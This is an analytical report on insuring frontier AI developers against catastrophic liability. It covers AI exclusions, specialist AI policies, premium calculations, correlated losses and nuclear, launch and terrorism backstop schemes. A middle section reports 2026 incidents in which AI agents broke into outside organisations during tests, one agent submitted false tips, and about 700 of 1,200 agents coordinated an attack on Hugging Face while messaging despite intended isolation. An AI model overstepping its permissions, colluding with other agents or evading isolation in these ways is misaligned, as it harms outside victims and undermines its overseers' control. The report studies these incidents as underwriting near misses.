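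Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected to the exclusions in October 2026. Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" that increased uncertainty and disputes. He accepted that AI agents and automated decisions create some "genuinely novel exposures", which he wants brokers, insurers and clients to manage together. Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes AI exclusions. It negotiates for buyers and so has an interest in keeping cover broad, but it places enough business for insurers to take the threat seriously.

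Studer's point about disputes is strongest where AI is one of several causes. If a walkway collapsed after an engineer relied on an unchecked AI calculation, the parties could argue for years over whether the injuries arose out of AI or the engineer's carelessness. His point matters less for frontier developers, because most claims about their products would plainly arise out of generative AI.

Exclusions in customers' policies can still increase the claims against a developer, because a business that has to pay for an AI accident without insurance has more reason to sue the company that made the model. CSIS notes that AI vendors' contracts cap what their customers can recover, but such a cap does not normally bind an injured third party.

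### Specialist AI policies

Specialist policies differ in what triggers a payment. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. It is mainly concerned with drift, the decline in a model's accuracy as the real world moves away from its training data. Suppose a software company guarantees that its mortgage-screening tool will misjudge no more than 2% of applications, and the tool misjudges 5%. A performance policy could pay for the shortfall without anyone having to prove negligence. CSIS reports that Munich Re insures a mortgage-screening tool, which the reinsurer evaluated itself.

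Other specialists cover claims by people an AI system has harmed. In April 2025, Armilla introduced a policy backed by Lloyd's of London, a market where insurers share risks. Leung and colleagues say the policy focuses on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and broader AI liability. S&P Global reports that Testudo, also affiliated with Lloyd's, covers companies when their generative AI "causes harm". AIUC covers AI agents. Leung and colleagues relied mainly on insurers' public descriptions and warn that the actual contracts may cover less.

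#### Testing and conditions

Insurers often price these policies using simulated tests of how frequently a system makes errors. AIUC also audits customers against its own safety standard, AIUC-1, and links the audit to insurance, according to Fortune (2025). Tests are better at measuring common errors than rare disasters. If a system completes 10,000 test tasks without a serious failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent would have about 300 serious failures in a million tasks.

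Some policy conditions suit a bank with one AI tool better than a frontier developer. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A developer that releases several models a year would have to keep adding them to its policy. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the insured can't explain. Anthropic states in its filing that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", which an insurer might quote when refusing a claim.

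Underwriters also ask for test results, records of human oversight and other evidence of safe management. Help Net Security warns that such answers can become warranties, promises that let the insurer deny a claim if they are untrue. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes deny directors' cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. The detailed records that developers need to get cover may therefore later help an insurer refuse payment.

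#### Limits and prices

Munich Re offers cover of up to $50 million, according to a spokesman. CSIS puts the maximum for specialist policies in general at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Insurers sell these policies to the major AI companies, which use them partly to reassure regulators and investors that an outsider has examined the risk.

Nobody has published a price for a frontier developer's liability cover. Price is probably not the main obstacle. At the 4.63% rate on line that an insurer quoted Chicago's airports after September 2001, $300 million of cover would cost $13.9 million a year, or about 0.04% of Anthropic's revenue of $35 billion in the year to September 2026.

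### How the limits compare with claims

The next table compares the largest specialist limit and OpenAI's reported cover with three amounts. It assumes that the policies cover the loss and have no retention.

| Loss | Amount | Share a $50m policy would pay | Share $300m of cover would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf River's claim against Google | $110m | 45% | 100% |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5bn | 3.3% | 20% |
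| AIUC's estimate for an AI catastrophe | $100bn | 0.05% | 0.3% |

Only Anthropic's settlement is an agreed payment. EconoFact calls it the largest copyright settlement in history, but it concerned how Anthropic obtained training data, not an accident. General liability policies usually cover copyright infringement only in advertisements, so Anthropic might have had to pay most of the settlement itself even if its policy had a much higher limit.

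Lawsuits over deaths are closer to the catastrophic liability that nuclear and launch insurers cover. Several plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged users to kill themselves. Section 230, a 1996 law, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. Moody's Analytics expects it to help AI companies less, because their models contribute materially to the content.

The largest figures are forecasts. Insurers that specialise in AI believe the biggest developers are building up potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, and AIUC's $100 billion is an estimate of direct damage from an event that has never happened. These companies sell AI insurance, so they benefit if buyers expect large losses. Allianz, a general insurer, takes a calmer view in *AI Risk* (2026), describing the risk as rising fast but losses as still lagging behind.

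A developer could try to combine several specialist policies into a tower. The tower would need 30 policies of $50 million each to cover a loss the size of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, and 2,000 to cover AIUC's $100 billion catastrophe scenario. Armilla, Testudo and AIUC all have backing from Lloyd's or links to it, so some of their policies may depend on the same insurers' capital, and a developer might not be able to buy the full limit from each.

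## Pricing an AI developer's catastrophic liability

An underwriter can price an AI developer's liability by following the same steps as for a refinery or a rocket, but the information each step requires is harder to get. An AI model has no fixed location, its developer may replace it several times a year, and courts have not settled when the developer must pay for harm the model causes. Suppose a developer wants $1 billion of cover for claims by outsiders, above the first $500 million.

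### Defining the insured event

A launch policy covers one flight and a nuclear policy covers one site, so the insurer and the insured can usually agree on when and where an accident happened. But a faulty AI model might do small amounts of harm in thousands of places for months. In 2024 Trout proposed insuring "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. He suggested defining them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the use of biological or other weapons, or harm to critical infrastructure.

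The insurer Allianz Commercial sorts AI losses into four categories, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026):

- **Direct:** the AI system itself causes the harm, for example by giving wrong advice.
- **Related:** AI contributes, but the loss comes from something else, such as executives misleading shareholders about it.
- **Accelerated:** criminals use AI to commit fraud or break into computers.
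- **Dependency:** something else goes wrong, and the loss grows because a business relies on AI and has no fallback.

A catastrophe policy for a developer would clearly include direct losses. It could leave most related losses to directors' insurance and most dependency losses to customers' own policies. Criminal misuse is the hardest category to assign, because it is uncertain whether courts would hold the developer responsible. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if they failed to secure their plants, and want similar responsibility for AI developers. Under such a rule, an underwriter would have to predict what criminals will do, as terrorism insurers must.

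The policy must also specify whether many claims from one fault count as one event. Help Net Security explains that claims-made policies usually treat related claims as a single claim and assign it to the policy in force when the first claim was made. Suppose one flaw produces $600 million of claims in each of three years. If each year's claims count separately, the $1 billion layer above $500 million pays $100 million a year, or $300 million in total. If all the claims count as one event, they total $1.8 billion and the layer pays its full $1 billion.

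### Choosing an exposure base

The premium should rise with the amount of risky activity, but each obvious measure of that activity misses something.

| Exposure base | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Accountants already check it | Falls when the developer cuts prices, even if use grows |
| Usage, such as tasks completed | Grows with the number of possible errors | Counts writing a poem the same as moving money |
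| Number of agents | Tracks work done without constant supervision | Ignores what each agent has permission to do |
| Capability level | Tracks the worst harm a model could do | Depends on tests and changes with each release |

Most insurers that cover technology companies base premiums on revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims, even after adding AI to the policy, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* predicts that prices for businesses that use agents will increasingly depend on what the agents are allowed to do, when a person must approve their actions and how closely the business monitors them.

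Revenue is a particularly poor measure for a developer because it leaves out the developer's own use of its models. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations during developers' internal tests, which earned no revenue. Under a revenue-based premium, a developer that kept its most capable model for its own research would pay nothing extra to insure it.

The early nuclear pools offer a better starting point. They compared each reactor with a standard one on type, use, power, location and containment. An underwriter could likewise charge for each million tasks the model performs, inside or outside the company, and adjust the rate for the model's capability, permissions and safeguards. Location has no direct equivalent, but the underwriter could partly replace it with the customers' industries, because an error in a hospital or a power grid can do more harm than one in an advertising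 agency.

Some usable measures already exist in law. Kierans and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act also presumes significant market impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. An underwriter could verify both numbers fairly easily, but neither measures how safe the model is.

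### Building scenarios without a blast radius

A refinery holds a known quantity of fuel, so an engineer can estimate the largest possible explosion and map how far the damage would reach. An AI model has no such physical limit, because it can run in thousands of places at once. The harm from a faulty model depends largely on how long it keeps running.

Suppose customers' agents complete 2 million tasks an hour, and an update causes a serious error in one task out of 10,000. If each error does $5,000 of damage and the developer has to pay for all of it, the developer's liability grows by $1 million an hour. It would owe $24 million if it withdrew the update after a day. If the update stayed in place, claims would reach the $1 billion layer after about three weeks and use it up after about nine. A developer that can find and stop a fault within a day is therefore a much better risk for this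 layer than one with fewer errors but poor monitoring. Chubb warns insurance buyers that AI incidents can unfold faster than people respond to them.

This calculation works for frequent small errors but not for a single disastrous action, such as an attack on a power grid. The underwriter needs separate scenarios for such actions. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum sort possible events into six families for CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers. The best-known total, from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, is $100 billion of direct losses, which Rosanes describes as a risk scenario rather than a forecast.

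Cyber insurance offers some comparisons, but the estimates measure different things. Trout lists a 2023 estimate of $30 billion for insured US losses from a 1-in-250-year cyber catastrophe. Another estimate from that year is that a major attack would cost the US economy $1.1 trillion over five years. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost about $10 billion worldwide, of which insurers paid about $3 billion. An AI developer's liability could be smaller than either the insured loss or the economic damage, because some victims would have no legal claim against the developer and others might sue a different company. An underwriter who used economic damage to estimate liability could therefore overstate the loss several times over.

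### The 2026 intrusions as near misses

AI developers have disclosed several incidents that an underwriter can treat as near misses. Hindustan Times reports that rogue agents hacked into websites and that one agent submitted false tips about unsolved murders. The table covers the intrusions with the clearest public accounts.

| Incident | Who was affected | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack |
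| Anthropic models, from April 2026 | Three organisations | Code from one model ran on 15 computer systems |
| Anthropic, disclosed September 2026 | Not identified here | A fourth hacking incident |

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, described the first incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). Anadolu Agency reported the next three intrusions in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), and Reuters reported the last in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026).

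The victims' costs do not appear to be public. A 2015 Ponemon Institute study of data breaches, cited in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), provides a rough substitute. The average breached company spent $1.07 million on lawyers, $990,000 on detection and investigation, and $170,000 on notifying people. At those averages, five intrusions would cost about $11 million, far too little to reach the $1 billion layer. The comparison is loose because the study is old and an intrusion may not expose personal data.

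The incidents are more useful for estimating frequency. If each victim counts once, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed five intrusions in roughly the first nine months of 2026, or 3.3 a year for each developer. The underwriter must multiply this by the chance that an intrusion grows into a loss of at least $1.5 billion:

- If one intrusion in 3,300 would do so, the yearly chance of a total loss to the layer is about 1 in 1,000.
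- If one in 170 would do so, it is about 1 in 50.

Nobody has enough evidence to choose between these figures. The count of near misses is also uncertain. Anthropic's first three intrusions happened during wrongly configured tests, so an underwriter might treat them as one failure, which would lower the rate to two a year. Other developers may have had fewer incidents or looked for them less carefully. An underwriter who charged more only to companies that disclosed intrusions would give the others a reason not to disclose any of their own.

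The Hugging Face attack also shows that an underwriter cannot treat copies of a model as independent. If each of 1,200 agents had misbehaved independently with a probability of 1%, about 12 would have joined the attack. METR found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. A single fault can therefore produce many harmful actions at once, even within one company.

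### One model as a shared site

When thousands of businesses use the same AI model, a fault in it can harm all of them at once, much as an explosion at a chemical park can damage every company there. For this reason, according to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of Aon thinks insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company but cannot price thousands of linked claims.

Suppose an insurer sells policies with a $1 million limit to 10,000 businesses, and each business has a 1% chance per year of claiming the full amount. Expected claims are $100 million a year. The table compares a portfolio of independent claims with one in which a twentieth of each business's risk comes from a shared fault.

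| Portfolio | Expected claims per year | Claims in a 1-in-1,000 year |
|---|---|---|
| All claims independent | $100m | About $130m |
| A 1-in-1,000 fault also hits half the customers | $100m | About $5bn |

The shared fault leaves the expected claims unchanged but makes the bad year almost 40 times as expensive. An insurer could hardly tell the two portfolios apart from ten years of ordinary claims. It would have to ask its customers which models they use and add up the policy limits for each model, as a property insurer adds up its coverage on buildings at one address.

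A faulty AI model, unlike a fire, can cause losses in places far apart. In *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, Bolivar reports the broker's warning that such failures could spread rapidly across industries and countries. Customers can limit their exposure somewhat by keeping a second supplier or delaying updates until others have tried them. Using several models helps less if they share weaknesses. Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* cites a European Systemic Risk Board study's warning that widespread use of similar models can also link losses. Allianz says different AI systems may depend on the same training data, cloud services or data centres.

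A failure that affects many customers at once need not overwhelm insurers. In 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted businesses worldwide and caused between $400 million and $1.5 billion of insured losses. Trout cites early reports that it did not substantially raise cyber premiums. But that failure happened once and mostly interrupted work, whereas a faulty AI system might also give thousands of customers bad advice or make harmful payments on their behalf.

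The policy limit caps what the developer's own insurer pays, however many customers claim. Linked claims still raise the chance that the insurer pays the full limit. They also make reinsurance harder to find, because the reinsurer may already cover the customers' insurers. If businesses around the world recover $3 billion from their own insurers, those insurers may then try to recover it from the developer. The reinsurer could end up paying for both the original claims and the developer's liability.

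### The price of a $1 billion layer

The table prices the layer of losses between $500 million and $1.5 billion, assuming that any loss that reaches the layer uses its full limit. The insurers' owners want a 10% return on capital, and expenses take 20% of the premium. The first premium column assumes that insurers spread the risk widely enough to hold only $100 million of capital against the layer. The second assumes that one insurer holds the layer alone and must be able to cover the average loss in the worst 0.5% of years.

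| Yearly chance of total loss | Expected claims | Premium with $100m of capital | Premium for the layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1m | $13.8m | $26.1m |
| 1 in 500 | $2m | $15.0m | $52.3m |
| 1 in 200 | $5m | $18.8m | $130.6m |
| 1 in 100 | $10m | $25.0m | $136.3m |
| 1 in 50 | $20m | $37.5m | $147.5m |

The highest estimate of the probability is 20 times the lowest, but it raises the premium less than threefold in the first column and less than sixfold in the second. The amount of capital the insurers hold matters about as much. At 1 in 200, the premium for the layer is seven times as high in one column as in the other. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, insurers would have few similar policies over which to spread the risk, so the premiums in the cheaper column may be too low.

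Trout's conversations with insurers suggest prices in the middle of this range. If the law required developers to buy a few hundred million dollars of cover, he expects some specialist insurers would sell it for about 6% to 10% of the limit. He gives typical rates of 0.05% to 0.5% for cyber cover and 0.3% to 3% for technology errors and omissions. At 6% to 10%, the $1 billion layer would cost $60 million to $100 million. But Trout expects insurers would probably not supply limits much above $500 million, so those rates may not be available for a layer this large.

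#### Evidence that would narrow the range

Waiting for claims would narrow the range very slowly. Suppose an underwriter gives the 1-in-1,000 estimate 90% weight and the 1-in-50 estimate 10%. The weighted average is 0.0029, or about 1 in 340, and a year without a loss would lower it by only about 1%. Other evidence could change the price faster.

| Evidence | What it would clarify |
|---|---|
| Complete records of near misses from every developer | How often dangerous incidents happen |
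| Drills that time how quickly a developer can stop a model | How often an incident could reach $500 million |
| Court rulings on developers' duties | How much of the harm developers must pay for |
| Lists of which insured businesses use each model | How much capital linked claims require |

Whether developers are strictly liable or liable only for negligence could alone change the annual premium by tens of millions of dollars. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100. If developers are liable however careful they are, the layer has the same chance of a total loss. If victims must prove negligence and would succeed one time in five, the chance falls to 1 in 500, and the premium falls from $25 million to $15 million in the first column and from $136.3 million to $52.3 million in the second. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that strict liability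 could harm the people it is meant to protect because it would sharply increase the cost of insurance.

Under a negligence rule, underwriters must also predict what courts will consider careful. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not equipping it with a working radio, although most tugboats then had none. An AI developer could likewise lose a case even if its safeguards matched those of its competitors.

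Public counts of AI incidents are a limited guide to risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative recorded 179 incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025, according to IT-Online. That is about a 2.5-fold increase, so if AI use grew faster than that, the number of incidents per use fell. The count also mixes minor errors with serious ones. Allianz is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros each and thinks they could cost insurers around $100 million in total. That total would not put AI among the 20 largest causes of commercial insurance losses.

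### Policy conditions and new model versions

Insurers can require safeguards as well as charge for risk. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover companies that do not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. For the $1 billion layer, an underwriter might care more about limits on what AI agents can do without approval, a tested way to stop a model within hours, and quick reporting of near misses.

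If the insurer can cancel the policy when the developer breaks a condition, victims may lose their compensation because of the developer's mistake. Under US launch insurance, the insurer must pay outsiders even if the company broke the policy's terms. An AI insurer could do the same and then recover some of the money from the developer. David Halbreich, the insurance lawyer interviewed by Help Net Security, advises companies to limit the consequences of wrong answers in an insurance application to important, deliberate errors.

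An AI developer may release a more capable model halfway through an annual policy, changing the risk after the insurer has set the premium. Insurers of rockets and nuclear plants mostly avoid this problem, because they can reassess the risk before every launch and a nuclear plant changes slowly. The developer's insurer could require notice and recalculate the premium whenever a new model passes an agreed level of capability or gains new permissions.

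Comparing the old and new versions of an AI model on the same tests would help detect increases in common failures, but ordinary testing can miss a doubling in rare ones. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a failure rate has doubled from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 23,500 test tasks for each version. To have the same chance of noticing a doubling from 1 in 100,000, the evaluator needs about 2.35 million for each version.

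According to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), cyber insurers have partly solved a similar problem by continuously scanning their customers' systems for weaknesses. Insurance Thought Leadership doubts that this will work for AI. An outsider can test a public chatbot but cannot see an agent's permissions or what data it uses. The insurer would need inside access, but the developer may fear that the insurer will use the information to dispute a claim. Insurers may also prefer not to look, because an insurer that finds a weakness and ignores it could be sued.

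### Evaluations and audits as underwriting data

Underwriters cannot easily turn AI models' test scores into a premium, although the scores are easy to get. Writing in Insurance Thought Leadership, the insurance consultant Joerg Proeve says insurers would need to show that a score predicts how often losses happen, how large they are and how they add up across many customers. He has seen no public demonstration of this. He also quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which wrote in June 2026 that current evaluations "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose".

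Trout is more hopeful because testers can put an AI system under stress quite cheaply, which nobody could do with an early nuclear plant. This helps with common failures. But the 2026 intrusions happened during tests, so stress-testing the most capable models can itself harm outsiders. Insurers would have to include that risk in the premium and check how well the developer isolates its tests.

Who performs the test also matters. The insurer Armilla has drawn on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, and AIUC puts systems through thousands of simulated attacks before insuring them. Proeve objects that the evidence is no longer independent when the evaluator is also the insurer. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the insurer's involvement helps. US car insurers fund an institute that rates car safety, and they want accurate ratings because they pay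 for the accidents. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays lacks this incentive to be accurate.

These arguments are compatible if the insurer keeps enough of the risk. An insurer that tests a model and could lose $100 million has good reason to be strict. But if it passes nearly all the risk to reinsurers and earns most of its money from issuing certificates, it has a reason to approve more models. A reinsurer should therefore ask how much the insurer would lose if its assessment were wrong.

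Even outside evaluators may have links to insurers. Trout, Dattani and Kvist disclose in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, sits on METR's board. Rune Kvist, AIUC's co-founder and chief executive, sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety. An underwriter who uses METR's findings should know about these links, though they do not show that the findings are biased.

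Audits of a developer's management can supply evidence that model tests miss, such as whether staff reported a warning and whether anyone acted on it. Kierans and colleagues cite interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers about nuclear security, which found that good records can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. They also use the Fukushima accident to show the weakness of formal compliance. Japan's nuclear industry had followed its procedures while overlooking uncomfortable information about risk, so an auditor who checked only the paperwork might have approved it.

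Evaluations and audits are good enough to set minimum standards, rank some developers and detect large changes between versions. They cannot yet show whether the chance of a $1.5 billion loss is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50.

### Would crude prices still restrain developers?

Kalinich told a Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that insurance changes behaviour and imposes standards (Kalinich, 2025, in *Guardrails and Growth*). The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that it will do so for AI. They expect AI insurers to follow cyber insurers, who base premiums mostly on a company's revenue and industry. Such prices may keep insurers solvent, but a company that spends more on safety will pay about the same as a careless competitor.

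In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the cyber insurance market grow. It hoped that insurers would discover which security measures worked and reward companies for using them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain why this largely failed:

- Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had little data. Attackers also changed their methods. An unexpected rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many premiums.
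- Insurers relied on questionnaires, which could not show whether a company had set up its safeguards properly. More thorough inspections risked driving customers to competitors.
- Lawyers sometimes kept the details of an attack out of written reports to protect the customer in court, so insurers could not learn which safeguards had failed.

Schwarcz and Wolff think most of these problems will be worse for AI, because experts agree less about which safeguards work and a victim may never learn that an attacker used AI. They make an exception for risks with frequent, visible losses, such as crashes of self-driving cars. For most AI systems, they would rather have governments require incident reports, audits and tests.

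Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but he did the research for his reply before joining, and AIUC did not fund it. He accepts that insurers may price individual developers poorly. But he argues that a premium based on a company's size or use of AI still rises as the company grows or uses more AI, so it can discourage developers from deploying their models too widely or too fast. It also makes them pay now for future harm they might otherwise ignore.

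His evidence is that cyber insurers have charged enough overall. Insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums in claims. Cyber insurers paid less than that even in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack. Among insurers of the largest and most complex risks, only the worst 5% or so paid out more than they collected between 2015 and 2017, and they rarely paid more than about 130% of premiums. Most of them recovered within a year or two.

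This evidence does not settle the disagreement, because Schwarcz and Wolff already accept that crude prices can keep insurers solvent. It also does not show that higher premiums led any company to do less. Trout attributes the high claims of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which encouraged attacks on people working from home. Whatever the cause, insurers did not foresee the claims and raised prices only afterwards. An insurer of AI developers that failed to foresee one very large claim might go out of business before it could raise its prices.

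Crude prices also remove a financial incentive for developers to be careful. Suppose a careful developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of using up the $1 billion layer and a careless one has a 1-in-200 chance. If insurers charge both the same, the careful developer saves nothing. If they could tell the two apart, it would save $5 million a year in the cheaper column of the price table and about $104 million in the other, depending on how much capital insurers need. The larger saving could pay for a good deal of safety research.

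The restraint Trout expects also depends on how much insurance developers buy. Even the highest price in the table, $147.5 million, is about 0.4% of Anthropic's yearly revenue of $35 billion. A premium that small is unlikely to slow a fast-growing company. At the same rate on line, a developer of that size would have to buy about $12 billion of cover for its premium to reach 5% of revenue.

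## Finding cover above what insurers will carry

Liability insurers will usually carry about $500 million for one nuclear site or rocket launch, and probably little more for an AI developer. If a company has no other arrangement, it pays for losses above that amount until its money runs out, and the victims bear the rest. US law provides extra money for nuclear accidents, launch accidents and terrorist attacks. Investors can also supply cover by buying catastrophe bonds.

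| Arrangement | Who pays | When they provide the money | The most it will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear second tier | All reactor owners | After the accident | About $15.8 billion |
| Launch indemnity | Taxpayers | After the accident, if Congress agrees | $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars |
| Terrorism programme | Taxpayers, then policyholders | After the attack | A share of up to $100 billion of losses a year |
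| Catastrophe bond | Investors | Before the disaster | The amount they invested |

### A bill for every reactor owner

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs liability for US nuclear accidents. If claims exceed the $500 million of insurance on a site, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts 95 reactors, including a closed one at San Onofre in California, so this second tier can raise about $15 billion. If a court finds that claims may exceed this amount too, owners owe up to 5% more, or $7.9 million per reactor.

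| Total claims | Site's insurance | Bill per reactor | All 95 reactors | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | $0.5bn | $15.8m | $1.5bn | $0 |
| $8bn | $0.5bn | $78.9m | $7.5bn | $0 |
| $20bn | $0.5bn | $165.9m | $15.8bn | $3.7bn |

Victims may have to wait for some of this money. Federal rules limit the charge to about $25 million per reactor per year, so owners could take seven years to pay the full $158 million. Once payments pass 15% of the available funds, a federal court must approve a plan for whom to pay first. Congress has promised only to consider further relief if the money runs out.

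Owners pay nothing for the second tier until there is an accident, but they accept the risk of a large bill if one happens. If insurers sold the same $15 billion of cover at a rate on line of 1%, the industry would pay $150 million a year, or about $1.6 million per reactor. That is more than the average premium for the first $500 million at a single-reactor site.

#### Why owners watch one another

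An owner pays the same second-tier charge whether the accident happens at its own plant or at someone else's. If each reactor has a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an accident that uses up the whole tier, the owner of one reactor would pay an average of about $150,000 a year. Only $1,600 of that comes from the risk at its own reactor, and the rest from the other 94.

The second tier therefore gives an owner little extra reason to improve its own plant, but a good reason to want the others to be safe. An owner that inspected the other plants on its own would receive only about 1% of the savings, so the owners need a joint body to inspect them.

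The nuclear utilities' property insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout describes a case in which a utility's managers had ignored warnings, and the Institute showed those warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Shared liability was probably not the main reason for this cooperation. Congress created the second tier in 1975, at only $5 million per reactor, but the owners did not found the Institute until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They also feared that another accident would turn the public and the regulator against the whole industry. Trout himself lists public trust and the threat of regulation among the reasons that self-regulation worked.

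#### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

Critics call the Act a subsidy because owners owe nothing above the cap of roughly $16 billion. A US accident as costly as Fukushima, at about $67 billion (¥10 trillion at ¥150 to the dollar), would leave about $51 billion of claims above the cap. If each reactor has a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of such an accident, the cap saves its owner about $500,000 a year in expected claims, or about $5 million if the chance is 1 in 10,000.

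Estimates of how much the Price-Anderson Act's liability cap subsidizes nuclear operators vary widely. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor a year under the 1988 version of the law. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000. For a reactor that generates 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the highest estimate is about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour and the lowest is less than 0.01 cents.

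One reply is that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. Trout argues that a cap well above the company's own means, combined with compulsory insurance, leaves victims better off than unlimited liability that nobody can enforce. This is convincing for a small owner, but an owner with $50 billion of assets could lose them all under ordinary law, while the second tier costs it at most $166 million per reactor.

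Trout also argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap and that the technology benefits people who do not pay for it. These arguments may justify a subsidy, but they also imply that one exists.

### Launch indemnity and the vote in Congress

For a licensed US launch, the federal government may pay claims above the insurance that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires. The eCFR's *United States payment of excess third-party liability claims* caps these payments at $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. If a company had to carry $100 million of insurance and faced $5 billion of claims, its insurers would pay $100 million and the government could pay $4 billion. The company would owe the other $900 million.

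The government would face some of these claims even without the scheme. Space treaties from 1967 and 1972 make the United States liable when its launches damage another country (Congressional Research Service, *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations*, 2025). The company's insurance therefore also protects taxpayers. The FAA says that foreign launch companies have similar support from their own governments, so US companies would find it harder to compete without indemnity.

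Payment depends on Congress:

1. The company tells the FAA that claims are likely to exceed its required insurance.
2. The government may join the legal defence, and the FAA must approve any settlement that public money will pay.
3. The FAA prepares a compensation plan and recommends where to find the money.
4. The President sends the plan to Congress.
5. Congress decides whether to approve the plan and provide the money.

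A launch company that relies on the government's indemnity takes some political risk, because Congress can vote against the plan to pay, whereas an insurer that refuses a valid claim breaks its contract. The government will not pay for harm from the company's wilful misconduct. But it can pay from the first dollar if the policy period has ended, or if the policy excludes a risk that is commonly excluded and that nobody can insure at a reasonable price.

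The annual defence bill extended the indemnity from September 2025 to September 2028, according to SpaceNews's December 2024 report on the final text. The statute's amendment history on CustomsMobile confirms that the bill became law and moved the dates in the neighbouring section on launch insurance to 30 September 2028. Congress first granted the indemnity in 1988 and has extended it many times, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *SASC Tees Up Extension of FAA Learning Period and Third Party Indemnification*.

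Launch companies pay nothing for this promise, and its value depends on how one measures it. For the invented launch with a maximum probable loss (MPL) of $112.5 million, accidents above that amount would cost the government an average of $6 per launch. But a private insurer would need capital to back its promise, and even at a rate on line of 0.1%, it would charge $4 million for $4 billion of cover. Estimates of the nuclear subsidy also leave out this cost of capital if they count only expected claims.

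The government's risk is greater for the largest rockets, because the $500 million cap on required cover leaves it exposed to accidents that are more likely. A free indemnity also gives the company no financial reward for making those accidents less likely, so the FAA has to rely on its safety rules.

### Sharing terrorism losses

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after many insurers had withdrawn terrorism cover. The Act requires insurers to offer this cover to businesses and requires the government to share the insurers' losses. In 2019, Congress extended the Act to the end of 2027.

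The federal government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies that an attack was terrorism and insurers' losses exceed $200 million in total. Each insurer bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the types of insurance the law covers, and the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible. Neither the government nor the insurer has to pay for losses beyond $100 billion in one year.

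Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of these premiums loses $700 million in an attack. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government pays the other $400 million.

The government charges no premium but recovers money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies. If the industry's losses stay below a threshold, which is more than $40 billion, the Treasury must collect 140% of what it paid. If an attack caused $10 billion in insured losses and the government paid $4 billion of that, policyholders would repay $5.6 billion. When losses exceed the threshold, the Treasury can choose to recover less.

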